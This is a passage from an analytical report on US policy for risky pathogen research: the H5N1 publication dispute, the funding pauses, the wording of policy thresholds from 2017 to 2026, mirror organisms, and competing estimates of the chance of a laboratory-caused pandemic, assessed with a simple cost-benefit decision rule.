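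In December 2011 the biosecurity board advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. The board's members gave no probability of misuse and relied mainly on how bad a pandemic from such a virus could be. The next month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind.

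On 30 March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after further revision.

The evidence about the danger had changed. The revised text made it clearer that ferrets did not die after catching Fouchier's virus through the air, whereas early reports had suggested a lethal airborne strain. The members also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds. There was also a practical reason. Nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details to flu researchers and health officials while keeping them from everyone else. (Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, still called this extremely difficult at the National Academies workshop in 2025.) In the simple decision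 rule, this difficulty lowered e, the share of the risk that withholding the details would remove, but did not affect p.

Board member Michael Osterholm complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Whether or not he was right, a third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper after hearing the same evidence. The board's reversal is therefore weak evidence that its first advice was mistaken.

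The 60-day pause lasted a year, ending in January 2013. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reported that new US rules followed in February. *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would specially review any funding proposal expected to produce H5N1-type viruses that spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. The rule covered almost exactly the experiments that had caused the dispute, and would not have applied to the mousepox experiment, for example.

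The virologists paused their work to give themselves time to explain its benefits and governments time to decide on rules. They had not planned any study of the risk to complete before resuming. The condition for ending the pause was therefore administrative, and they met it without learning much more about the probability of an accident or an attack.

### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science* in Washington, because European rules on dual-use exports covered some information about dangerous pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. American officials had used similar reasoning about ciphers in the 1970s. Fouchier at first said he would submit the paper without a licence, then applied for one under protest and received it within days, in late April 2012.

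The requirement depended on the virus and the type of information, so officials did not have to show that this paper was dangerous. The European rules exempted basic scientific research, but Erasmus and the government disagreed about whether making a bird virus airborne counted as basic. Erasmus went to court over the principle. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

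Officials granted the licence in a few days, so it caused little delay. The more serious problem was that they could have refused it, and one government would then have blocked a paper that the American board, after two reviews, had advised publishing.

### The 2014 accidents and the funding pause

In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that staff at one of its Atlanta laboratories had sent colleagues anthrax bacteria they wrongly believed were dead, potentially exposing dozens of people. On 1 July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a cold-storage room on the NIH campus. Later that month the CDC reported that another of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Nobody became ill in any of the three incidents.

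On 17 October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 NIH projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them. HHS said it was reviewing the research partly because of "recent U.S. biosafety incidents" and partly to keep up with new technology.

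The 2014 accidents changed the evidence only slightly, because none involved a virus that researchers had enhanced and specialists already had better evidence that dangerous viruses escape. SARS had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escape led to a death outside the laboratory. The 2014 accidents should have changed the mind of anyone who thought that good laboratories did not make such mistakes, but few experts can have thought so by then.

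A pause in flu experiments at universities would have prevented none of these mistakes, which were failures to kill bacteria, keep samples apart and track old stocks. A defender of the pause could still argue that they happened in some of the best-funded laboratories in the country, and that a lapse in routine precautions matters most when the virus is most dangerous. The H5N1 shipment is the strongest support for this argument, because senior CDC managers did not hear of it until more than a month after its discovery.

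The accidents had a far greater effect on how much attention people paid. In July 2014 a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch cited them in a public call to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. By then the group's main argument was nearly three years old, and most of the evidence for it was older.

Unlike the 2012 pause, this one came with a plan to study the research's risks and benefits. The White House science office started an evaluation, for which NIH commissioned a long study (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The office issued guidance in January 2017 on how departments should review such research. HHS adopted a framework that December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. According to Feedstuffs, NIH director Francis Collins said this was in response to the framework's release, so the condition for ending the pause was again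 administrative.

The three-year pause caused long delays for the few projects it affected. ASPR's *Research Reviews* describes two bird flu projects that peer reviewers had approved in 2013. In 2014 their gain-of-function money went to other experiments within the same awards, and NIH did not release funds for the original work until 2019. By then HHS reviewers had judged that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well.

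### Four ways of wording the threshold

The US government has written its threshold for this research four times since 2017, always in words rather than numbers. The first version is in HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), usually known as P3CO. A policy of May 2024 replaced it, and the U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy* (2024) explains that policy. The third version is in Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), and the fourth is in the policy of 20 July 2026.

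| Document | How likely the outcome must be | What the outcome is | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS framework, 2017 | "Reasonably anticipated" | Making, transferring or using an enhanced pathogen that is likely highly transmissible and likely highly virulent in people | Departmental review before funding |
| U.S. government guidance, 2024, stricter category | "Reasonably anticipated" | Making, transferring or using an enhanced pathogen that may pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security | Review by the funding agency and the department |
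| White House order, 2025 | The work must "seek or achieve" it | One of seven outcomes, where "significant societal consequences" could result | Suspension, or an end to funding in some foreign countries |
| US Government policy, 2026 | The work seeks it, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it | Almost the same seven outcomes, where "significant negative societal consequences" could result | Prohibition of federal funding |

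The 2017 definition was narrow. It used the word "likely" four times and excluded pathogens found in nature, surveillance work, and the virus strains that manufacturers grow to make vaccines. A project that fell within the definition then had to meet eight criteria, such as having no feasible safer alternative. Unusually, the framework also let officials remove a pathogen from its scope if they jointly decided, based on new information about the risks or benefits, that this level of review was no longer appropriate.

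ASPR reports that HHS reviewed four projects under the framework. It approved the two bird flu projects with changes and found the relevant parts of the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. There may have been so few reviews because few people proposed such work, or because the funding agency, which decided which projects to refer, read "likely highly virulent" strictly. We can't tell which from the number of reviews alone.

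COVID-19 exposed a weakness in that phrase, because a virus that kills about 1 percent of the people it infects might not count as highly virulent, yet it can kill millions. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the 2024 policy to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, China. Scientists still disagree about where the pandemic began, so it was much better evidence about L, the size of the possible loss, than about the probability that research would cause a pandemic. It was still a good reason to lower the threshold, because the decision rule justifies acting on a smaller probability when the possible loss is larger.

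The 2024 policy had two categories. The stricter one could cover any pathogen that researchers modified in the relevant way. The other applied to nine types of outcome in listed pathogens and toxins. The list omitted some organisms, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

The policy never took full effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the executive order came on 5 May 2025, the day before institutions had to start following the policy. The order cited COVID-19 as having revealed the risk of research without adequate safeguards, but it cited no new finding about the danger. The change of administration explains the timing better than any change in the evidence.

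The 2017 framework had already listed the order's seven outcomes, with small differences in wording, and required reviewers to give "extra care" to projects involving them. In 2025 the list became grounds for suspension, and in 2026 for prohibition. The 2017 item about disrupting immunity applied only to work "without clinical or agricultural justification", an important limit that the later versions omit.

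"Seek or achieve" is also an odd test for preventing danger, because it covers researchers who aim for a dangerous result and those who already have one, but not those who run a high risk of getting one by accident. It would not have covered Jackson and Ramshaw until their mice died. The 2026 policy fills this gap by adding "substantial risk".

### What the words of the 2026 policy mean

The 2026 policy does not define "substantial risk", a serious omission because people disagree widely about what such phrases mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

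The policy defines a similar phrase, "has the potential". An outcome meets the definition if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely. "Substantial" presumably means more likely than "non-trivial", though the policy does not specify how much more. The 2024 policy had defined "reasonably anticipated" in nearly the same words as "has the potential".

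The lower threshold, which triggers a review, covers research that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes. Taken literally, this includes anything possible, but an official who read it as "has the potential" would exclude highly unlikely cases. The wording is even looser for ongoing federally funded work, which researchers must stop if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous gain-of-function research.

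All these phrases refer to the chance that an experiment will produce a dangerous organism, not the chance that the organism will then escape or that somebody will misuse it. A 30 percent chance of making a flu virus more transmissible might mean a chance of a pandemic well below or well above one in a million, depending on the virus and the laboratory.

A second condition concerns the severity of the harm. Research counts only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as substantially negative effects on one or more areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects on several sectors, including hunting and tourism, can together count as significant.

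This condition largely determines which experiments are restricted, because the list of outcomes is very broad. Microbiologists routinely put antibiotic-resistance genes in laboratory bacteria, which fits the item about resistance to treatment. That work remains legal to fund because it is judged incapable of causing terrible harm. But "could" sets no minimum probability, and someone pessimistic enough can imagine how many ordinary experiments might lead to a hospital surge.

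Under a footnote to the definition, the benefits of research for medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the possible harm. One project might therefore be prohibited and another with the same risk allowed because it is more useful. This is sensible policy, but it makes the definition harder to apply.

### The review body and the computational exemption

A single independent review body is supposed to settle doubtful cases. Its members must include experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The body has 90 days, where practicable, to recommend whether a project falls outside the prohibited category, or 30 for urgent work. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. This is an improvement on the 2017 arrangement, in which the agency that wanted to fund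 a project decided whether anyone else would review it.

Purely computational research is exempt from the prohibition, even if it uses software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that under the policy, the White House will also convene a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

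The case for the exemption is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a study of AI in the life sciences, told the National Academies workshop that such designs are hypotheses, and that the need to filter and test them in a laboratory limits the risk for now. Gronvall added that nobody can reliably predict how a design will perform in the laboratory. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory was more worried. She argued that powerful threats might now come from code and that safeguards should be in place before problems appear.

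The exemption makes sense as a rule about accidents. It is weaker against misuse, because a stranger could download a design and make it without federal money. The policy's definition of serious consequences mentions information hazards, so policymakers were aware of this kind of harm. They seem to have decided to monitor it rather than restrict it, which fits Sunstein's idea of studying a risk when the evidence for it is weak.

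### What has happened since July

The executive order had asked for a new policy within 120 days. The policy arrived more than ten months late, but the suspensions went ahead in the meantime. In June 2025, NIH told researchers in its *Implementation Update* (2025) to identify by the end of the month any remaining projects that met the order's definition, and said it would accept no requests for exceptions. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

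NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that those projects must wait for the new guidance and the review body. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The guidance was due within 120 days, by 17 November, although the policy's opening section allows agencies 180 days.

In early December ASPR still said it would give details of the review body "at a later date". It said a federally funded research centre would run the body to protect its independence, and it listed no reviews for 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of regulatory changes, still had the NIH guidance on its watchlist in late November, although NIH had published guidance on a related policy, about screening orders for synthetic DNA, on 13 November. The prohibition has existed since July, but the procedure for deciding which doubtful projects it covers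 does not seem to be working yet. Some researchers have waited about 18 months for a decision.

In August, NIH also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, first issued in 1976, with a biosafety policy covering a broader range of hazards.

### Whether reviewers can apply such words consistently

The US Government argues that the new policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a "single, clear standard". NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defends it by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue at all. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he stresses that the policy is the first to explicitly prohibit dangerous gain-of-function work.

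There is a good argument for using a verbal definition instead of a list, because a definition based on outcomes can cover a virus that nobody has made yet. A list will miss new threats, as Sam Weiss Evans objected. A single review body should also become more consistent as its decisions accumulate, the way courts give meaning to vague terms such as "reasonable care". That will help researchers only if they can read the decisions. The body has to report on its recommendations every year, but it is allowed to leave out sensitive information.

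Microbiologists mostly doubt that the standard is clear. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports robust oversight but says that the broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. A specialist quoted by Infection Control Today asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. According to Huxiu, Gronvall thinks the policy is intended to discourage all infectious-disease research.

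These critics have an interest in lighter rules, so Lipsitch's view is more telling. He has argued for years that controls are too weak. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus, and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer and more specific than the old guidance. He said the 2026 policy could be implemented in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

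The handling of tuberculosis suggests that he is right to worry. In 2024 officials deliberately left the bacterium off their list of pathogens for dual-use review. A year later, though the facts about the bacterium had not changed much, officials suspended about 20 projects on it under different wording. Neither decision was absurd. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. But researchers who study drug resistance may well produce resistant strains, which cause serious disease.

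The penalties may also make the threshold applied in practice lower than the written one. Researchers who fail to recognise that their work has become dangerous can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, but nobody is penalised for reporting too much or dropping a useful project. When the definition is vague, a cautious university will tell its staff to avoid anything close to it. This could happen even if the review body turns out to be reasonable.

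Officials could measure consistency by giving the same 20 proposals to several panels and counting how often the panels agreed. The panels would probably agree about airborne H5N1 and about ordinary cloning in a harmless strain of *E. coli*, so the results for tuberculosis would be much more informative.

### Mirror organisms

The 2026 policy also prohibits funding for mirror organisms. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Life on Earth uses mainly left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA, and a mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists have made some mirror proteins and short stretches of mirror DNA, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

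In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells. They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that attack bacteria probably could not infect it either, which would remove a natural check on its spread. The scientists thought making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but that research on mirror molecules continue.

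This is a strong form of precaution because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make the organism. Even the Berg letter was based on more evidence, since by 1974 researchers were already putting foreign genes into bacteria. The evidence on mirror life consists of inference from well-established facts about how molecules fit together. No one has experimented with the organism, and there has been no accident or near miss.

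Huxiu reports that scientists are divided over a ban and that no government has yet passed a law against the research. One objection is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists who issued the warning replied that some nutrients have no handedness. Another objection is that a ban on something so distant is premature and could discourage work on mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly.

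Nobody can settle the first objection, about the probability of harm, at present, but it may not need settling because a ban on a project that hardly anyone is pursuing costs very little. If the ban cost $10 million a year and removed half the risk of a $10 trillion loss, the threshold under the decision rule would be a probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. A theoretical argument that most relevant experts take seriously can plausibly meet that threshold. The restriction's main weakness is that it only controls American federal money, and a mirror bacterium made anywhere else would be just as dangerous.

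The second objection has more force against the rule's wording. Mirror organisms appear only in a footnote to the first of the seven outcomes, "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent", but making a new kind of cell does not enhance an existing agent. The policy also defines a biological agent as one capable of causing harm, and whether mirror organisms could cause harm is the point in dispute. And it is unclear whether a chemist "seeks" to create a mirror organism by building a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, which is a major step towards a mirror cell but also a useful tool for making drugs. A separate clause that named whole mirror cells and expressly allowed work on their parts up to a stated point would have avoided all three problems.

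Researchers can test part of the theory without making the organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror versions of bacterial molecules and measuring the response. A strong response would weaken the case for the ban, and no response would strengthen it. The 2024 warning allowed for such evidence to change its conclusion, but the 2026 policy has no equivalent provision beyond a general review at least every four years.

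## Estimates of the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic

During the funding pause of 2014 to 2017, several scientists estimated the risk of gain-of-function research. They all multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads widely. The two best-known estimates used the same American accident records but differed by a factor of about 40 million.

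### The estimate that supported the pause

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published in *mBio* in December 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that work on flu viruses altered to be both virulent and transmissible would cause a pandemic. They calculated this chance per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory operating for one year.

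**Infections.** Biosafety level 3 (BSL3) is the second-highest of four containment levels. From 2004 to 2010, US BSL3 laboratories reported four infections with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly. They did about 2,044 laboratory-years of work with these agents in that period, so the infection rate was 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. The BSL3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year.

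One simulation put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 10 to 20 percent. Simpler models gave 5 to 60 percent, and Lipsitch and Inglesby used this wider range. For each laboratory-year, multiplying that range by the 0.2 percent chance of a worker being infected gives a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

To estimate deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby used a world population of about 7 billion and the share infected in past flu pandemics, 24 to 38 percent. They assumed that the virus would kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. The upper figure is the recorded death rate for H5N1 bird flu in people.

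The published estimate ranges from 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The stated inputs give about 1,700 to 1.9 million, and the journal later issued a correction, but the difference hardly matters in a range this wide. These figures are averages over all possible outcomes. In at least 99.8 percent of laboratory-years nobody would be infected, and in a very few, millions of people would die.

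The top of the range is about 1,100 times the bottom. The death rate accounts for a factor of 60 and the chance of spread for a factor of 12, so the range is wide mostly because of uncertainty about a virus that might not exist yet.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They wrote that the estimate might be too high because many of these laboratories exceed BSL3 standards, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels while the four infections come only from BSL3 laboratories, and because some other countries have weaker standards.

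### Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory

Ron Fouchier, whose team in Rotterdam had made one of the airborne H5N1 viruses, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that the historical average ignored the precautions at his own laboratory. His staff handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets and worked in pairs when handling animals. They were vaccinated against H5N1, and would get antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after any possible exposure.

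He started from the same American records but counted people instead of laboratories. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate at less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. Ten people had access to his laboratory, which gives less than one infection in 7,000 years before allowing for its special precautions. He then lowered this estimate step by step.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction |
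|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | No adjustment | Cut to a tenth | 10 times |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | 65 percent effective | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80 percent effective | 5 times |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | No adjustment | Cut to a hundredth | 100 times |
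| Quarantine | No adjustment | Cut to a hundredth | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets instead of people | No adjustment | Cut by half | 2 times |

The first four steps reduce the chance of an infection to about one in a million per year. The other three reduce the chance that it spreads from 5–60 percent to 0.00025–0.003 percent. Fouchier concluded that an infection with onward spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

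The reductions in the table multiply to a factor of about 40 million. The starting rate, the vaccine and the drug contribute a factor of about 200, and these estimates at least start from accident records or clinical data. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from four round numbers. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual safety measures worked, and assumed that together they made infection at least ten times less likely. For quarantine, he reasoned that a quarantined worker would meet at most one person, instead of about 100 over five days.

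### What the replies established

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, found a statistical mistake in the first step. If nobody has observed an event in *n* years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per year, at 95 percent confidence, but Fouchier had used 1/*n*. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had been spent on viruses in BSL3 laboratories, a record of no infections would be compatible with a rate of 0.15 percent, close to the 0.2 percent he was disputing. The real number of relevant years was smaller, and nobody had published it.

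They also thought he had counted some protection twice, because many of the workers in the accident records were already vaccinated or got prompt treatment. They estimated from clinical studies that treatment probably reduces the amount of virus a worker sheds by a factor of 5 to 8, rather than the factor of 100 he had used.

The most damaging objection is that several of Fouchier's safeguards depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Multiplying the reductions assumes that each safeguard works at full strength even when the others fail. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, those workers get neither drugs nor quarantine, so the two measures together cannot cut the average risk of spread more than tenfold, however well they work for everyone else. Unnoticed infections are a realistic worry because investigators could not find a direct cause for most past laboratory infections.

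Workers can also mistakenly send a dangerous sample to another laboratory, where the sender's sealed cabinet cannot protect people. CDC staff made this mistake in 2014 with anthrax, H5N1 and Ebola virus.

Finally, when an event's calculated probability is very small, a mistake in the calculation may be more likely than the event. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that Fouchier's model was badly wrong, and the true risk in that case was 1 in 10,000 a year, that possibility alone would add 1 in 100 million a year to the overall risk, over 300 times his highest estimate.

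Fouchier made some good points too. The average American laboratory was a poor guide to the risk at his, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had not adjusted for safeguards that must have reduced the risk somewhat. He also noted that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infection. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by his account just over a handful of laboratories had done the airborne bird flu work, which makes perhaps 60 laboratory-years over the decade. Even if the chance of an infection were 0.2 percent per laboratory-year, there would be an 89 percent chance of seeing none in that time.

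Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank, then accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) assumed 30 such laboratories working for ten years, a 10 percent chance that an infection would become a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did, and calculated 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz added that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that expected number of deaths.

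Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, rejected the assumptions of 30 laboratories and a 10 percent chance of spread. Using his own figure of about 1 in 100,000 for the chance of spread would cut the estimate of 14 deaths to 0.0014. The number of laboratories makes no real difference, because the estimate is per laboratory. Fouchier conceded that his tenfold reduction for the special safety measures was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu strains, and that biosafety measures could not stop theft.

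Fouchier's figure is not believable as a probability of disaster because it makes almost no allowance for unnoticed infections, theft or mistakes in the model. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more defensible for an ordinary BSL3 laboratory but probably too high for the best ones, though neither calculation could establish by how much.

### The Gryphon study

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consulting firm, to provide an independent assessment under a $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The firm released a report of about a thousand pages in December 2015 and revised it in 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, by lead investigator Casagrande (2016), describes an eight-month study of accidents, deliberate acts and benefits, limited to influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS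 and MERS.

To assess the risk of accidents, Gryphon modelled how equipment and people could fail, then simulated how an outbreak might start and whether it would escape local control. Its staff interviewed researchers and safety officers to fill gaps in the literature, such as how many ferrets an experiment uses.

Gryphon mostly estimated how much an altered virus would add to the risk of working with the natural one, because it lacked the data for a trustworthy absolute figure. Casagrande told a National Academies meeting in February 2016 that most dangerous laboratory accidents start with a human error, yet the firm had found very little data on how often laboratory workers make errors. It had data on animal bites, but for most other mistakes it had to borrow error rates from other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and transport.

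Comparing the risk from an altered virus with the risk from the natural one avoids much of this problem. A worker might overfill a centrifuge tube once in 100 attempts or once in 10,000, but if the rate is the same for both viruses, it cancels out when one risk is divided by the other. For example, Gryphon estimated that altering a recently circulating seasonal flu strain to evade existing immunity would make an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape control and could cause ten times as many deaths. The altered strain would therefore be 20 to 30 times as risky, whatever the accident rate.

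The main findings, as Casagrande presented them in January 2016, were these:

- **Flu in general:** the worst plausible result was a strain that spread as well as a pandemic virus and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected. It would be more dangerous than any known natural strain.
- **Bird flu:** making it more transmissible between people could greatly increase the risk, because natural strains spread too poorly to cause a pandemic. No other change added risk.
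- **Coronaviruses:** greater transmissibility again added the most. SARS would need only a modest increase to become a pandemic threat, and MERS a large one.
- **Growth in the laboratory:** a virus that grew to higher concentrations than natural strains was the only kind of alteration that made a worker's infection significantly more likely.

These findings helped separate the few worrying experiments from the many others. But a ratio is not enough to decide whether the work should stop, since thirty times a tiny risk may still be tiny. Casagrande acknowledged this and said much of the disagreement came from different views of acceptable baseline risk. He saw little sense in stopping funding for work on a new strain while continuing to fund work on a more dangerous natural strain.

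Gryphon also changed the natural strain it used for comparison, though the laboratories and accidents it considered stayed the same. In January it compared altered viruses with the 1918 flu. By February it had accounted for the immunity many people had gained from the related 2009 pandemic, and it treated the 1957 flu as the most dangerous natural strain. The 1957 strain would now infect over 100 times as many people as the 1918 strain, but would be a tenth as deadly. Compared with the 1957 strain, extra transmissibility added little risk, while extra deadliness could multiply the risk by ten or more.

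### How critics and the biosecurity board used it

The draft did include a tentative absolute figure, which *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quoted and criticised. Gryphon knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu. It assumed that three infections might have gone undetected, and calculated that such laboratories together could start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

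Klotz complained that this was a guess, that the chapter often failed to give its sources, and that Gryphon had left out the recent CDC accidents. He still used Gryphon's numbers, which implied a chance of about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year that a bird flu laboratory as safe as one that handles SARS would cause a pandemic. If a pandemic killed 90 million people, the expected toll would be 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz called for a ban on work with live airborne strains.

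He thought that even this was about 50 times too low. Gryphon had estimated that only 2 percent of infections in seasonal flu laboratories would cause a local outbreak, and that 20 percent of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Klotz argued that the local outbreak was an unnecessary step, because one infected worker could start a pandemic directly. Klotz's argument seems too strong. The dispute is again about whether somebody notices the infection in time, and health checks and isolation could plausibly stop some infections before they reach the community.

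In its May 2016 draft, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016) drew on several sources, including the study and a separate ethical analysis that NIH had commissioned. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board advised the government to end the pause once a system of oversight was in place. The pathogens covered by the 2017 framework closely resemble those in Gryphon's worst case. The framework set no maximum probability, which was understandable given the state of the data but left reviewers without the benchmark Casagrande had asked for.

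### Benefits without numbers

The decision rule also needs an estimate of the harm from a restriction, which is mostly lost benefits. Gryphon found several benefits it considered important. Altering flu viruses to grow faster was essential for producing enough vaccine and could make it available sooner in a pandemic. Growing viruses that resist a new drug helped get the drug approved. Experiments on what makes animal flu spread helped health officials decide which strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare in advance, although other kinds of data contributed more. The summary gave no estimate of lives saved for any of these benefits.

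The clearest benefit of gain-of-function research is to vaccines, but it comes mainly from making viruses grow well, so it is a poor argument for making H5N1 airborne. The main practical argument for doing so is surveillance. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia partly because H5N1 samples there had mutations that ferret experiments had identified.

Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that surveillance for warning mutations improved any decision, because nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so officials looking for it might have been falsely reassured. They also pointed out that Fouchier could not easily defend both the safety and the usefulness of his viruses. If adaptation to ferrets makes a virus less dangerous to people, the mutations found in ferrets are a poor guide to what threatens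 people. This is a strong objection to the surveillance benefit, but it doesn't apply to what researchers might learn about how flu spreads.

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted reviewers to compare the research's benefits with the good the same money would do in safer flu research or public health. That is the right comparison, but it requires forecasting the benefits of the alternative as well. A decade later, the value of the research was still in dispute. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the work had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines.

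### Opposite answers from the same rule

The decision rule is to restrict when p exceeds C/(eL). Suppose ten laboratories do this work, and stopping it would cost $100 million a year. As in the earlier example, a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and the restriction would halve the risk. The threshold is then a 1 in 50,000 chance per year that any of the ten laboratories causes a pandemic.

| Source of the probability | Chance of a pandemic per year, ten laboratories | Value of the restriction per year | Restrict? |
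|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $5 billion to $50 billion | Yes |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's numbers, raised 50 times | About 1 in 11,000 | $450 million | Yes |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's numbers | About 1 in 560,000 | $9 million | No |
| Fouchier | Below 1 in 3.3 billion | Under $1,500 | No |

Better estimates of the benefits would not settle the disagreement between the first and last rows. The research would have to be worth more than $5 billion a year to justify the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate, while almost any benefit would justify the risk that Fouchier estimates. In the middle rows, whether the research is justified depends on whether infected workers usually cause a local outbreak before a pandemic, a technical question that few officials would have thought to ask.

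### Data that would narrow the gap

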